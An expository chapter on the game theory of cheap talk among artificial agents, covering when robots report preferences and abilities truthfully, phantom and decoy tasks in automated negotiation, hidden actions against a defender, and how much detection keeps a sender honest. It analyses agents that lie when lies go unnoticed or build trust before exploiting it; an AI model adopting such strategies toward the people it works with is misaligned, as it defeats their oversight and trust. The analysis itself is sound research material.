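Many coordination problems have no spillover, but the agents disagree about where to meet. Game theorists call this the Battle of the Sexes, after a story about a couple who want to spend the evening together, though one prefers the opera and the other a boxing match. *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry* (Farrell, 1987) showed that if the agents know each other's rewards, talking about what they intend to do helps them coordinate, but never guarantees it if they disagree even slightly. *A Battle-of-the-Sexes Game with Incomplete Information* (Banks and Calvert, 1992) made the strength of the preferences private, so the agents have to find out who has more at stake as well as coordinate.

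Suppose two robots must meet at the north or the south gate to hand over a load. Robot 1 prefers north and robot 2 prefers south, and both know this. A robot earns 1 if they meet at its preferred gate and nothing if they go to different gates. If they meet at the other robot's preferred gate, a flexible robot earns *H* and a stubborn one earns *L*, where 0 < *L* < *H* < 1. Each robot is flexible with probability *p*, independently of the other, and only it knows whether it is flexible.

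If one robot is flexible and the other stubborn, the total reward is highest when the flexible one gives way. Ganguly and Ray (2023), in *Information revelation and coordination using cheap talk*, ask when the robots would truthfully report which type they are. Both report at the same time. If the reports differ, the robots meet at the favourite gate of the one that reported being stubborn. If the reports are the same, each robot chooses a gate at random because neither has a better claim.

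The odds of this random choice must make each robot indifferent between the two gates. Suppose both earn *t* at the other's favourite gate, and robot 2 goes to its own favourite with probability *s*. Robot 1 then earns 1 − *s* on average by going to its own favourite and *st* by going to robot 2's. These are equal when *s* = 1/(1 + *t*), and each robot then earns *t*/(1 + *t*). With *H* = 0.9 and *L* = 0.5, two flexible robots earn 0.47 each and two stubborn ones earn 0.33 each. In both cases, the robots go to different gates about half the time.

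Now consider a flexible robot that might pose as stubborn. If its partner is flexible, the partner gives way, and the robot earns 1 instead of *H*/(1 + *H*), a gain of 1/(1 + *H*). If its partner is stubborn, the truth would have led to a meeting worth *H*. After the lie, the partner thinks both are stubborn and goes to its own favourite gate with probability only 1/(1 + *L*). The liar does best to go there too, but it earns *H*/(1 + *L*), a loss of *HL*/(1 + *L*). The lie doesn't pay if

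*p*/(1 + *H*) ≤ (1 − *p*) *HL*/(1 + *L*).

A stubborn robot might pose as flexible to avoid missing a stubborn partner. It would earn *L* instead of *L*/(1 + *L*) with such a partner, a gain of *L*²/(1 + *L*). With a flexible partner it would lose 1/(1 + *H*), because the partner would no longer give way. This lie doesn't pay if

(1 − *p*) *L*²/(1 + *L*) ≤ *p*/(1 + *H*).

Combining the two conditions gives the range in which both types tell the truth:

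*L*²(1 + *H*)/(1 + *L*) ≤ *p*/(1 − *p*) ≤ *HL*(1 + *H*)/(1 + *L*).

Solving each side for *p* gives exactly the bounds in Ganguly and Ray's first theorem,

(*L*² + *L*²*H*)/(1 + *L* + *L*² + *L*²*H*) ≤ *p* ≤ (*LH* + *LH*²)/(1 + *L* + *LH* + *LH*²).

For *H* = 0.9 and *L* = 0.5, *p* must therefore lie between about 0.24 and 0.36. At *p* = 0.5, a flexible robot earns 0.69 by telling the truth and 0.80 by posing as stubborn. The upper limit is always below one half, so full revelation fails whenever flexible agents are in the majority. The odds at the upper limit are *H*/*L* times those at the lower limit, so the range narrows as the two types become more alike.

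Ganguly and Ray examined all 81 combinations of equilibrium play that could follow truthful reports. Only one both has actions that depend on the reports and survives a small change in *p*.

For *p* above the range, Ganguly and Ray describe an equilibrium in which stubborn robots always tell the truth and flexible ones sometimes lie, more often as *p* rises. With the same *H* and *L*, this equilibrium exists for *p* between 0.36 and 0.58. The share of all robots that admit to being flexible stays at 36% for all these values of *p*. When half are flexible, 27% of the flexible ones claim to be stubborn. For *p* between 0.58 and 0.71, a similar equilibrium exists in which 37% of the flexible robots claim to be stubborn.

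### What keeps the reports honest

A flexible robot that poses as stubborn risks failing to coordinate with a partner that really is stubborn. Without this risk, it would gain by lying, whatever *p* is. Suppose the robots agreed to choose the gate by a fair coin toss whenever their reports matched. By lying, a flexible robot would earn 1 instead of (1 + *H*)/2 with a flexible partner, and (1 + *H*)/2 instead of *H* with a stubborn one. Ganguly and Ray conclude that truthful reports require some failures to coordinate.

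The failures also have to be a risk for both robots. Suppose only robot 1 reports, and the robots meet at its favourite gate if it says it is stubborn and at robot 2's favourite if it says it is flexible. A flexible robot 1 would always claim to be stubborn and earn 1 instead of 0.9. Taking turns to report doesn't help either. Once robot 1 has admitted to being flexible, a flexible robot 2 can earn 1 by claiming to be stubborn but only 0.47 by telling the truth. Ganguly and Ray prove that when only one agent speaks, or the agents take turns, no equilibrium has truthful reports that affect what the agents do.

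Li, Yang and Zhang find the same mechanism in *Pre-Communication in a Coordination Game with Incomplete Information*, where the strength of a preference can take any value between 0 and 1. For example, two firms choosing a technical standard each have an incentive to exaggerate how much they prefer their own, because the firm that reports the stronger preference gets its way. If both send the same message, each insists on its own standard when its preference is above a certain threshold, so they may clash by choosing different ones. The messages that claim the strongest preferences cover the widest ranges of preference strength, so a clash is more likely when both firms send them, and this risk discourages exaggeration. A central coordinator that always chose the best joint outcome from the reports would let the firms use different standards only when that was best for them jointly. Exaggeration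 would then no longer risk a wasteful clash, and each firm could convey at most two different messages.

Truthful reports can therefore reduce the robots' rewards by more than the information in them adds. The table gives each robot's average reward when *H* = 0.9, *L* = 0.5 and *p* = 0.3, values within the range where full revelation works.

| How the robots choose a gate | Average reward per robot |
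|---|---|
| No messages, and both robots follow the same rule | 0.41 |
| Truthful reports of flexibility, as above | 0.60 |
| A fair coin, or always the same gate | 0.81 |
| A planner that knows both rewards | 0.85 |

The robots can toss the coin by radio. Each sends a 0 or a 1 at random, and they meet in the north if the numbers match and in the south if they don't. As long as one robot's number is random, the other can't influence the result. The messages reveal nothing about the robots' rewards, but the robots always meet. Ganguly and Ray note that this earns more than full revelation, but they set it aside because they want to know when agents reveal information and they require two identical agents to follow the same rule. If the robots can agree on a convention in advance, each loses only 0.04 by never finding out who is flexible.

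### Reporting only which outcome one prefers

So far both robots have known which gate the other prefers. In *Communication, Renegotiation and Coordination with Private Values* (Heller and Kuzmics, 2022), each agent's preference is also private. Each agent has a number *u* between 0 and 1. An agent earns *u* if both choose right, 1 − *u* if both choose left, and 0 if they choose differently. An agent with *u* = 0.9 strongly prefers right, one with *u* = 0.55 slightly prefers it, and one with *u* = 0.2 prefers left.

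If the agents reported their exact numbers and then chose the side with the higher total reward, everyone would exaggerate. All agents with *u* above one half would claim to be at 1. But they have no reason to lie if they report only which side they prefer, and choose right if both say they prefer right and left otherwise. An agent that prefers left always gets it by telling the truth, and an agent that prefers right can only reduce its chance of getting it by saying "left". This is true whatever each agent believes about the other's preferences, so the rule works for any distribution of *u*, whereas truthful reports of flexibility were an equilibrium only for some values of *p*.

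Heller and Kuzmics also give a reason to expect agents to end up with a rule like this. They call an equilibrium communication-proof if, whatever the agents have said, another round of talk could not move them to an equilibrium that is at least as good for every type each agent could still be and better for some. They prove that an equilibrium is communication-proof exactly when the agents never miscoordinate, choose the side they both prefer whenever there is one, and send messages that reveal only which side each prefers. These equilibria differ only in how the agents settle disagreements, for example by always going left or by tossing a coin.

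Another chance to talk removes the threat that keeps reports of intensity honest. When both robots at the gates have said that they are stubborn, each can expect 0.33 from choosing at random. If they could talk again, they could toss a coin and each expect 0.75. But if flexible robots expected that coin toss, they would claim to be stubborn from the start. Fully honest reporting therefore requires both robots to accept 0.33 when they could easily agree on something better.

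This result shows that agents can coordinate even when their rewards are private and partly conflict. Heller and Kuzmics give the example of a 1997 American radio spectrum auction, in which firms used the last digits of their bids to signal which regions they wanted and so divided the market between them. Heller and Kuzmics's equilibria are also efficient enough that even a planner who knew everyone's preferences and could dictate their actions could not make some types better off without making others worse off.

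The agents still lose the information about how strong their preferences are. In one of Heller and Kuzmics's examples, *u* is equally likely to be close to 0.1, just below 0.5, just above 0.5, or close to 0.9. Every communication-proof equilibrium gives the agents an average reward of 0.60. In another equilibrium, the agents reveal some of this information and average about 0.627, although those with strong and opposite preferences sometimes fail to coordinate. A planner that maximised the total reward would get them an average of 0.65.

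The result also doesn't help the two firms with a positive spillover. In Heller and Kuzmics's main model, an agent earns nothing unless both choose the same side, so it never wants to mislead its partner about which side it will choose. A high-cost firm, however, earns a unit from its partner's investment without investing itself, so it has a strong incentive to mislead its partner, and another round of talk would not change that.

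### How truthful people are

People often tell the truth when these models predict they will lie. In *Communicating in a Coordination Game with Private Information* (Cabrales, Drouvelis and colleagues, 2025), 144 students played Ganguly and Ray's game for 20 rounds, each with a randomly chosen partner. The outcome a student's partner preferred was worth either 0.65 or 0.90 points to the student, with a 40% chance of the higher value, and each point was worth one pound. A third of the students played in pairs where both could send a message, a third in pairs where only one could, and a third without messages.

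About 80% of the reports were true, 78% when both students reported and 81% when only one did. The result when both reported agrees with the theory, because at these values full revelation is an equilibrium if the chance of being flexible is between 33% and 40.2%, and the experiment set it at 40%. If everyone else followed the equilibrium, a flexible student would have lost only about a fifth of a penny on average by posing as stubborn, so this part of the experiment shows little about whether people resist a temptation to lie.

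The reports by a single speaker are better evidence against the prediction. A flexible speaker would have gained ten pence by claiming to be stubborn if the listener had believed the report and acted on it, but 79% of the reports by flexible speakers were true. Stubborn speakers had nothing to gain from lying, and 82% of their reports were true. The difference is not statistically significant, so the temptation to lie seems to have had little effect. Some of the false reports were probably mistakes or experiments, since they were almost as common among speakers who had nothing to gain from them.

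Telling the truth may also have cost less than the ten pence suggests. Only 72% of listeners gave way when a speaker claimed to be stubborn, while 88% chose their own preferred outcome when a speaker admitted to being flexible. At these rates, a flexible speaker could expect 0.79 points from telling the truth and giving way, compared with 0.72 from claiming to be stubborn and insisting. Listeners who refused to give way usually earned nothing in that round, but their refusals made lying less attractive, much as missed meetings do in the equilibrium with two speakers. The 39 false claims of stubbornness were too few to confirm this, and the flexible speakers who made them earned slightly more than the honest ones.

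Students coordinated in 69% of games when one could speak, 63% when both could, and 52% when neither could. When only one student speaks, an honest report makes it clear who should give way. If both speak and honestly report the same type, they still have to guess, and such pairs coordinated only about half the time, as the theory predicts. The advantage of one speaker over two was modest. The difference in earnings was significant only at the 10% level over all 20 rounds, and at the 5% level in the last ten.

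Cabrales and colleagues suggest that people dislike lying. In their game, a flexible speaker tells the truth if lying feels worse than losing ten pence. This would explain why one-way talk worked, and it fits the model of lying costs described earlier. Ganguly and Ray's theorem about one speaker assumes that agents care only about the rewards in the game, so the experiment doesn't refute it. But the experiment does show that the theorem is a poor guide to people who are playing for small sums and know they won't be on the losing side in every round. Their honesty may also fade, since a 2023 study by Blume, Lai and Lim, cited by Cabrales and colleagues, found that aversion to lying declines as players gain experience.

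## Misreporting what one is able to do

Agents that divide work among themselves need to know what each of them can do, but often only the agent itself knows its own abilities. A robot that can lift heavy crates will usually be the one sent to lift them. If lifting drains its battery and the drain counts against its individual reward, the robot may gain by reporting that it can't lift them.

### Turning missing actions into costly ones

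The theory of private rewards covers this case with a substitution that Harsanyi proposed. Every agent is given the same list of actions, containing everything that any of them might be able to do. If an agent can't perform an action, its payoff from that action is set so low that it would never choose it. Suppose lifting a crate reduces an able robot's reward by 4. An unable robot is modeled as able to lift the crate, but with a penalty of 1,000, so it leaves the crate on the floor, just as it would if lifting were not on its list. Its partner's uncertainty about which actions it can perform becomes uncertainty about a number in its reward function. The payoff must be worse than anything else that could happen to the agent, whatever the others do. A penalty of 10 would be too small if lifting could earn the robot 12.

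The firm with an investment cost of 110 was almost such a case, since it would have behaved the same way had it been unable to invest. In the model, "I can't" and "it would cost me too much" are the same message, so the self-signalling test applies to both. With a positive spillover, that firm was tempted to overstate what it could do, but an agent that wants to avoid a burdensome job will understate it.

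The substitution relies on the agents being rational. A robot that loses 1,000 in reward for lifting a crate might still lift one if it were badly programmed or still trying out actions at random, whereas a robot without an arm cannot. A partner that doubts the robot's rationality may therefore expect different behavior in the two games. *An epistemic analysis of the Harsanyi transformation* (Hu and Stuart, 2002) shows that conclusions about the original game may not hold after the substitution unless there is common belief in rationality, meaning that every agent believes the others are rational, believes that they believe this, and so on. The paper also shows how to preserve the conclusions without that assumption, using a model from Aumann and Brandenburger that represents the agents' beliefs explicitly.

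### A hard job and an easy job

In a constructed example with numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic short, two robots have to clear a site by doing one hard job and one easy job. Each robot receives 6 units if both jobs get done and 0 otherwise. Doing the hard job lowers a robot's total by 4 units, and doing the easy job lowers it by 1. Each robot has a 0.2 probability of being unable to do the hard job, independently of the other, and only that robot knows whether it can.

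Both robots report at the same time whether they can do the hard job. If only one says it can, that robot does it. If both say they can, a coin toss decides which one does it. If both say they can't, they abandon the site and spend nothing. The reports are binding, so a robot that said it couldn't do the hard job can't take it on afterwards.

A robot that can't do the job has no reason to lie, because claiming ability could only get it assigned the job. The reward for a robot that can do the job depends on both robots' reports, as follows:

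| The able robot reports | Partner reports "able" | Partner reports "unable" |
|---|---|---|
| "Able" | 3.5 | 2 |
| "Unable" | 5 | 0 |

If the partner always tells the truth, the able robot expects 0.8 × 3.5 + 0.2 × 2 = 3.2 from telling the truth and 0.8 × 5 = 4.0 from claiming to be unable. So full revelation is not an equilibrium, even though both robots want the site cleared and either would do the hard job itself rather than leave it undone.

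If every robot claimed to be unable, though, no site would be cleared, and a robot that admitted its ability would earn 2 instead of 0. In the symmetric equilibrium, able robots lie often enough that both reports earn the same on average. If the partner reports "able" with probability *x*, reporting "able" earns 3.5*x* + 2(1 − *x*) and reporting "unable" earns 5*x*. These are equal when *x* = 4/7. Since 80% of robots are able, an able robot must admit it with probability (4/7)/0.8, or about 71%.

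Both robots then report "unable" with probability (3/7)², so they abandon about 18% of sites, compared with 4% if they told the truth. More than half of all claims of inability are false. Able robots earn 2.86 on average instead of 3.2. Robots that really are unable lose more, with their earnings falling from 4.0 to 2.86, because their partners refuse the hard job more often.

Making the robots more capable does not help. *x* depends only on the costs and the reward, so if just 1% of robots were unable, able robots would admit their ability about 58% of the time and the pair would still abandon 18% of sites. Truthful reports become an equilibrium only when each robot is unable with probability 3/7 or more, because an able robot that claims to be unable then runs too great a risk that its partner can't do the job either.

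There are also two equilibria in which one robot always claims to be unable and the other always tells the truth. The truthful robot earns 2 when it is able, its partner earns 4, and they abandon a fifth of the sites. Each robot would prefer the other to be the truthful one.

Lying becomes more attractive if a robot can take back its claim. Suppose an able robot claims to be unable, but can step in if its partner says it is unable too. If the partner is truthful, lying earns the robot 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 2 = 4.4, because it no longer risks losing the site. The risk of failure discourages lying here, as it did for the two robots choosing a gate. A payment to whoever does the hard job could discourage lying without any sites being abandoned.

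The incentive to understate ability exists because the hard job is a burden, and it can disappear when agents want the tasks. *Edge Manipulations for the Maximum Vertex-Weighted Bipartite b-matching* (2023) studies rules for matching agents with tasks, where agents report which tasks they are connected to and how many they can take on. Every task has a positive value, and the agents are bound by their reports. Under one of the rules, an agent that understates its capacity receives only tasks it would have received anyway, so it cannot gain. It also cannot gain by hiding a connection. This rule may not find the best possible matching, but it always achieves at least half of that matching's value.

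### Hidden, phantom and decoy tasks

An agent can also avoid work by misreporting what it already has to do. Zlotkin and Rosenschein (1996), in *Mechanism design for automated negotiation, its application to task oriented domains*, worked out when programs that negotiate over who does which tasks gain from this. Their results concern private tasks and goals. Any agent can do any task, and the effort a task takes is the same for every agent and known to all, so no agent has a private ability to misreport. The problem closely resembles that of private actions, because inventing a task and denying an ability can both make an agent look unsuitable for the work it wants to avoid.

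In their main example, two agents set out from a post office with letters to deliver. They can exchange letters before leaving, and each must return at the end. Each agent declares its letters, and the two then agree on the deal that maximises the product of their gains, calculated from the declared letters. If several deals do equally well, they choose one of them at random. An agent's gain is the distance it would have travelled alone minus the distance it travels under the deal.

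Suppose address A is two kilometres from the post office and address B is one kilometre away in the opposite direction. Both agents have letters for both addresses, so each would travel 6 kilometres alone. If they divide the addresses, the one that goes to A travels 4 kilometres and gains 2, and the one that goes to B travels 2 kilometres and gains 4. The assignment is random, so each gains 3 on average.

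Now agent 1 claims to have another letter, for address C, three kilometres beyond B. Agent 2 would not agree to go to C, because that trip is 8 kilometres and agent 2 would travel only 6 working alone. Agent 1 therefore has to take C and can drop off the letters for B on the way, while agent 2 goes to A. In fact agent 1 turns round at B. It gains 4 every time, and agent 2 gains 2. Agent 2 never finds out that the letter for C did not exist, because agent 1 never had to hand it over.

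Zlotkin and Rosenschein call this a phantom task. A decoy task is also invented, but the agent can produce it if asked, for example by writing a letter on the spot. The third lie is to hide a real task. If agent 1 hides its letter for B, it appears to need only the 4-kilometre trip to A, so it would appear to gain nothing from a deal that sent it there. The deal sends it to B instead, where it also delivers the hidden letter and again gains 4.

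Both lies work because the agents agree on a fixed division of the letters. They could instead hold a lottery in which one agent delivers everything and the other stays at the post office. If both declare their letters truthfully, each travels 6 kilometres half the time and gains 3 on average, as before. If agent 1 invents the letter for C, the full round appears to be 12 kilometres long, and the lottery gives it to agent 1 with probability 3/4 to equalise the declared gains. Agent 1 skips C, so its real gain is 6 − ¾ × 6 = 1.5, half of what it gains by telling the truth. The other quarter of the time, agent 2 does the round and asks for a letter that doesn't exist. If agent 1 hides its letter for B instead, it does the round only a third of the time, but otherwise it must still deliver the hidden letter itself, so its average gain is 2.67, also less than 3.

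In general, whether a lie pays depends on how the costs of tasks combine. Write *c*(*X*) for the cost of doing a set of tasks *X*. Zlotkin and Rosenschein distinguish three classes of domain, each contained in the one before:

- In a subadditive domain, doing two sets of tasks together never costs more than doing them separately: *c*(*X* ∪ *Y*) ≤ *c*(*X*) + *c*(*Y*). Delivering letters by any road network and returning to the start has this property.
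- In a concave domain, extra tasks never add more to a large set than to a smaller set within it: *c*(*Y* ∪ *Z*) − *c*(*Y*) ≤ *c*(*X* ∪ *Z*) − *c*(*X*) whenever *Y* contains *X*. Letters have this property if the roads form no loops, and so do queries to a shared database.
- In a modular domain, only the overlap between two sets saves anything: *c*(*X* ∪ *Y*) = *c*(*X*) + *c*(*Y*) − *c*(*X* ∩ *Y*). An example is sending faxes, where each destination costs one call however many faxes go there.

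For each class, the table lists the lies that benefit the agent who tells them in at least one case, or "none" if no lie ever does. Besides fixed divisions and lotteries for all the work, it includes mixed deals, in which the agents make up two bundles of tasks and draw lots for who takes which.

| Kind of deal | Subadditive | Concave | Modular |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed division | Hiding, phantom, decoy | Hiding, phantom, decoy | Hiding |
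| Mixed deal | Hiding, decoy, and phantom if unpunished | Hiding | Hiding |
| Lottery for all the work | Decoy, and phantom if unpunished | None | None |

The lottery for all the work does best in every class. The agents lose nothing on average by using it, because in any subadditive domain it can give them the same expected gains as the best mixed deal. Concealing a task doesn't help under the lottery because the liar has to do that task even when it wins. In a concave domain, an invented task adds at least as much to the liar's own declared workload as to the joint workload, so the liar has to do all the work at least as often as if it had told the truth. A phantom task could always be exposed under the lottery because the partner may have to carry it out, so a large enough penalty deters the lie even in domains that aren't concave.

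Decoys remain a problem when the roads form loops. In one of Zlotkin and Rosenschein's examples, agent 1 would travel 6 units alone and agent 2 would travel 4, while one round for all the letters takes 7. The lottery gives each a gain of 1.5. Agent 1 then declares a decoy letter for an address on its own way home. Its declared trip stays at 6, but the joint round, which did not pass that address, lengthens to 9. Agent 1's chance of having to do the round falls from 64% to 61%, and it skips the decoy when it does. Its gain rises to 1.72 and agent 2's falls to 0.5. Agent 2 loses far more than agent 1 gains, partly because agent 2 sometimes makes the longer trip to deliver the decoy.

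An agent can use this trick even when its partner keeps its letters private. Zlotkin and Rosenschein prove that an agent that knows only that its own tasks take more work than its partner's can construct a decoy that may help it and will never hurt it.

These results apply when two agents carry out the deal they agreed on and their tasks don't interfere with each other. When one agent's actions can help or obstruct the other, new lies may become profitable. Zlotkin and Rosenschein (1991), in *Incomplete Information and Deception in Multi-Agent Negotiation*, found such lies in a simple world where agents rearrange blocks. Sometimes an agent's goal is obvious but its importance is private. Two cars at an intersection can tell from the lanes where each wants to go, but not how urgent the other's journey is. Zlotkin and Rosenschein, in *Mechanisms for Automated Negotiation in State Oriented Domains*,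 compared two ways of handling declarations of importance and found the stricter one more stable and the more tolerant one more efficient.

### Actions the partner has never thought of

In the two-job example, each robot knows the probability that its partner can do the hard job. Harsanyi's method requires such knowledge, but an agent may never have thought of some action. It then assigns no probability to a partner that can perform the action, and no type in its model of the game has it. Giving the action a very low payoff doesn't solve this, since listing it at all would imply that the agent has thought of it.

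An agent that has never thought of an action is in a different position from one that considers it unlikely. An agent that gives its partner a 1% chance of being able to climb walls can raise that figure when it finds footprints on the far side. Bayes' rule, the standard way to revise probabilities, cannot raise a probability of zero. If an agent starts at zero and then sees its partner climb a wall, the rule doesn't determine what it should believe. Equilibrium is also hard to justify here, because it assumes that agents correctly anticipate each other's strategies, and an agent cannot anticipate a strategy that relies on an action it hasn't thought of.

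Unawareness also makes it easier to withhold information. In Kartik's model, a receiver could treat silence as a sign of the lowest state because it knew what the sender might have reported. A robot that has never imagined that its partner can climb won't notice that the partner hasn't mentioned climbing and won't ask about it, so rules that reward truthful answers have little effect. The climber can hide its ability by saying nothing, without the false statement that an able robot needs to avoid the hard job in the two-job example.

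*Synthesis of Deceptive Strategies in Reachability Games with Action Misperception* (Kulkarni and Fu, 2021) works out what an agent can gain from such a hidden action. An attacker and a defender take turns. The attacker tries to reach a goal, and the defender tries to keep it away forever. Both see every move, but the defender initially knows only some of the attacker's actions. The attacker knows all the actions and which ones the defender is missing. Kulkarni and Fu model this as a hypergame, in which each player may have a different game in mind, so the defender's game can leave out the hidden actions.

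When the attacker uses a hidden action, the defender sees it, adds it to the list of actions it knows the attacker can take, and may infer others. If the defender thought the attacker could climb only one or two stairs at a time and then sees it jump five, it can conclude that three and four are possible as well. Kulkarni and Fu represent this with a fixed rule that updates the list based on the actions already on it and the one just seen. The attacker knows this rule, so it can plan when to reveal each action.

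Their smallest example has four positions. The defender moves the game to either a gate or a courtyard. From the gate, the attacker can reach the goal only by using its hidden action. From the courtyard, every attacker action returns the game to the defender's turn. A defender that knew all the attacker's actions would choose the courtyard every time and never lose. The misinformed defender thinks both moves are safe. The attacker should therefore use only its known action in the courtyard and wait for the defender to choose the gate. If it used the hidden action in the courtyard, it would gain nothing, and the defender would learn to avoid the gate for good.

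Whether hiding actions helps the attacker depends on what counts as winning. Kulkarni and Fu prove that it never gives the attacker an additional winning position if winning requires a strategy that reaches the goal in finitely many steps, whichever seemingly safe moves the defender makes. Hiding actions can make dangerous moves look safe to the defender, but the moves that really are safe still look safe too, so the defender may always happen to choose one of those, such as the courtyard.

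Suppose instead that the attacker only needs to reach the goal with probability 1, however long it takes, and that the defender has some chance of choosing each move that seems safe. The defender will then eventually choose the gate. If it picks between the two moves with equal probability, the chance of avoiding the gate ten times in a row is less than one in a thousand. Hiding the action therefore lets the attacker almost certainly win from a position where it otherwise could not.

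Kulkarni and Fu also computed the effect in a capture-the-flag game on a five-by-five grid. The attacker has to take two flags from the defender's territory, and the defender doesn't know that the attacker can jump over walls and cut through fences. Seeing one jump reveals that the attacker can jump in all four directions. Cutting a fence reveals only that the attacker can cut fences, but the defender can then use the gap too. If the defender knows all the attacker's abilities from the start, the attacker can force a win from 6,133 of the 6,388 positions. If the abilities are hidden, the attacker wins with probability 1 from 6,370. The additional 237 are 93% of the positions from which an informed defender would have been safe. When the attacker had to take the flags in a fixed order without colliding with the defender, hiding its abilities let it win from 144 of the 156 positions where an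 informed defender would have been safe.

These figures count positions and do not measure how long a win takes or how often it would happen in ordinary play. They also assume a defender that never suspects it is missing something and treats all seemingly safe moves alike. A defender that habitually chose the courtyard would be safe even though it didn't know about the attacker's hidden actions. Since Kulkarni and Fu's players are pure opponents, the attacker loses nothing by keeping its actions secret until it needs them. But agents that share some goals have a reason to reveal what they can do, because a partner that doesn't know about an ability cannot plan to use it.

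In these games, the attacker reveals its hidden action the first time it uses it, because the defender sees every move. Kulkarni and Fu suggest that if the defender could see only the resulting positions, it might attribute the change to an action it already knew, and the attacker could then use its hidden action repeatedly. Even when every action is visible, observation can expose only a false denial of ability. Doing the hard job proves that a robot can do it, but a robot that never does it may be either unable or unwilling.

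## Reports that cannot be checked afterwards

Reports about the world can be as hard to check as claims about ability. Under partial observability, the sender can lie about what the hauler cannot see, and the lie may go unnoticed because the hauler still sees only part of the mine after it has acted. The threat of a fine or a loss of trust does not deter the sender if nobody will notice the lie.

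### Lies, mistakes and bad luck

A receiver usually learns only the result of the action it took. If the scout says that a flooded tunnel is dry, the hauler discovers the lie when it drives into the water. If the scout says that a dry tunnel is flooded, the hauler stays out and never sees that the tunnel was dry. A lie that keeps the receiver away from something is therefore less likely to be discovered than one that draws the receiver towards it.

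The receiver may see a bad result but be unable to tell which of several causes produced it. Suppose a scout tells a hauler every day which of two dry tunnels is the rich one, and the hauler goes there. The scout's survey mixes up the tunnels one day in ten. The poor tunnel always yields a poor load, and the rich tunnel yields one on the one day in ten when the digging goes badly. The hauler thinks the scout deliberately swaps the tunnels in its report one day in five.

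After an honest report, the probability of a poor load is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19. After a swapped report, it is 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.91. The other 9% of lies lead to a full load because the survey was wrong and the swap corrected it. Over all days, the hauler brings home a poor load 33% of the time. Of these poor loads, 54% follow a lie, 24% result from an honest mistake, and 22% result from bad luck. A hauler that accused the scout of lying after every poor load would be wrong 46% of the time.

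If the hauler could inspect both tunnels every evening, it could rule out bad luck but not mistakes. In this example, 69% of the false reports would be lies.

A long record helps, but much less if the sender lies only occasionally. An honest scout's reports are false 10% of the time. If the scout lies one day in ten, 18% are false. The hauler would need about 56 evening inspections for this difference to reach two standard errors, a common threshold for ruling out chance.

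### How much detection honesty requires

When the same agents deal with each other repeatedly, a sender may stay honest to keep the receiver's trust. Suppose the sender earns *v* in each round that the receiver believes it, and nothing once the receiver stops listening. A lie that the receiver believes earns the sender an extra *g* in that round. After each round, the receiver may see a warning sign, such as a poor load. The sign appears with probability *q* after a lie and with probability *f*, the false alarm rate, after an honest report. The receiver believes the sender until the first warning sign and never again. The discount factor *d* can include the chance that there is no next round.

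Let *V* be the value to an honest sender of having the receiver's trust. The sender earns *v* now and keeps the trust with probability 1 − *f*, so

*V* = *v* + *d*(1 − *f*)*V*, which gives *V* = *v*/(1 − *d*(1 − *f*)).

A single lie brings *g* immediately but lowers the probability of keeping the trust from 1 − *f* to 1 − *q*. This costs the sender *d*(*q* − *f*)*V*. Honesty therefore pays if

*g* ≤ *d*(*q* − *f*)*v*/(1 − *d*(1 − *f*)).

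To show that the sender can't gain from lying, it is enough to check a single lie. The sender faces the same choice between lying and telling the truth in every round while the receiver still trusts it, so if it doesn't gain from one lie, it won't gain from a series of them.

Solving for *q* gives the detection rate that honesty requires:

*q* ≥ *g*(1 − *d*)/(*dv*) + *f*(1 + *g*/*v*).

The table uses *g* = 2, *v* = 1 and *d* = 0.9, for which the required rate is about 0.22 + 3*f*.

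| False-alarm rate *f* | Detection rate required | Value of trust to an honest sender | Average rounds until a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.22 | 10.0 | No false alarms |
| 0.05 | 0.37 | 6.9 | 20 |
| 0.10 | 0.52 | 5.3 | 10 |
| 0.20 | 0.82 | 3.6 | 5 |
| 0.26 | Impossible | 3.0 | 4 |

Without false alarms, the receiver needs to notice fewer than one lie in four. Each percentage point of false alarms raises the required detection rate by three points. One point keeps the gap between *q* and *f* the same, and the other two compensate for trust being worth less to a sender that expects to lose it soon even if it reports honestly.

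If the hauler treats every poor load as a warning sign, *q* is 0.91 and *f* is 0.19. With the same *g*, *v* and *d*, honesty requires a detection rate of at least 0.79, so the scout stays honest. If the survey were wrong two days in ten instead of one, *f* would rise to 0.28 and *q* would fall to 0.82, and no detection rate would be high enough to keep the scout honest. A less accurate survey makes the scout less honest as well as less well informed, because lies are harder to tell from honest mistakes.

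When the threat works, the scout never lies, so the hauler knows that any poor load has some other cause. The hauler must still stop listening after a poor load, because otherwise the scout would start lying. Both agents then lose the benefit of honest reports, although neither is at fault.

A receiver can reduce this loss by ignoring the sender only temporarily after a warning sign. With *f* = 0.05 and *q* = 0.6, seven rounds are enough to deter lying, but six are slightly too few. With seven rounds, the value of trust to an honest sender is 8.1, compared with 6.9 if the receiver never listens again.

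The condition has to hold for every lie the sender could tell, and *g* and *q* differ between lies. So a sender may be honest about everything the receiver will eventually see and lie about the rest. If the warning sign is as likely after the truth as after a lie (*q* = *f*), the right side of the condition is zero and no amount of patience keeps the sender honest.

Even certain detection doesn't always keep the sender honest. With *q* = 1 and *f* = 0, honesty still requires *d* to be at least *g*/(*g* + *v*), which is two thirds in this example. If both agents know which round is the last, the sender has nothing to lose by lying in it, so the receiver ignores that report. The sender then has nothing to lose by lying in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

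### When a good record means little

The argument about the last round assumes that the receiver knows the sender's reward. Earlier formal analyses of games with a known end left no room for reputation, even when a player would like to be seen as tough or benevolent. *Reputation and Imperfect Information* (Kreps and Wilson, 1982) showed that reputation can matter in these games if the other players are slightly unsure of that player's payoffs.

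With private rewards, a sender can also gain by hiding which reward it has. In *A Theory of Credibility*, Sobel (1985) models an agent that must decide whether to trust another whose motives are uncertain. The other agent can show that it is reliable only through its actions, and it becomes credible by repeatedly giving accurate and valuable information. Sobel uses this to explain how long-term arrangements can work without binding contracts, and describes when an agent does better to exploit its reputation.

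A constructed example shows why a hostile sender might tell the truth first. On each of two days, a hauler chooses between two roads. It gains the day's stake if it takes the right road and loses that amount otherwise. The stake is 1 on the first day and 5 on the second. A scout knows which road is right, and the hauler finds out each evening. With probability 0.6 the scout is friendly and always tells the truth. Otherwise it is hostile and gains whatever the hauler loses, and vice versa.

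A hostile scout lies on the second day, when it no longer needs its reputation. If it also lies on the first day, it gains 1, but the hauler then knows that it is hostile and ignores it, so the scout gains nothing more on average. If it tells the truth on the first day, it loses 1 but keeps the hauler's trust and gains 5 the next day, for a total of 4 instead of 1.

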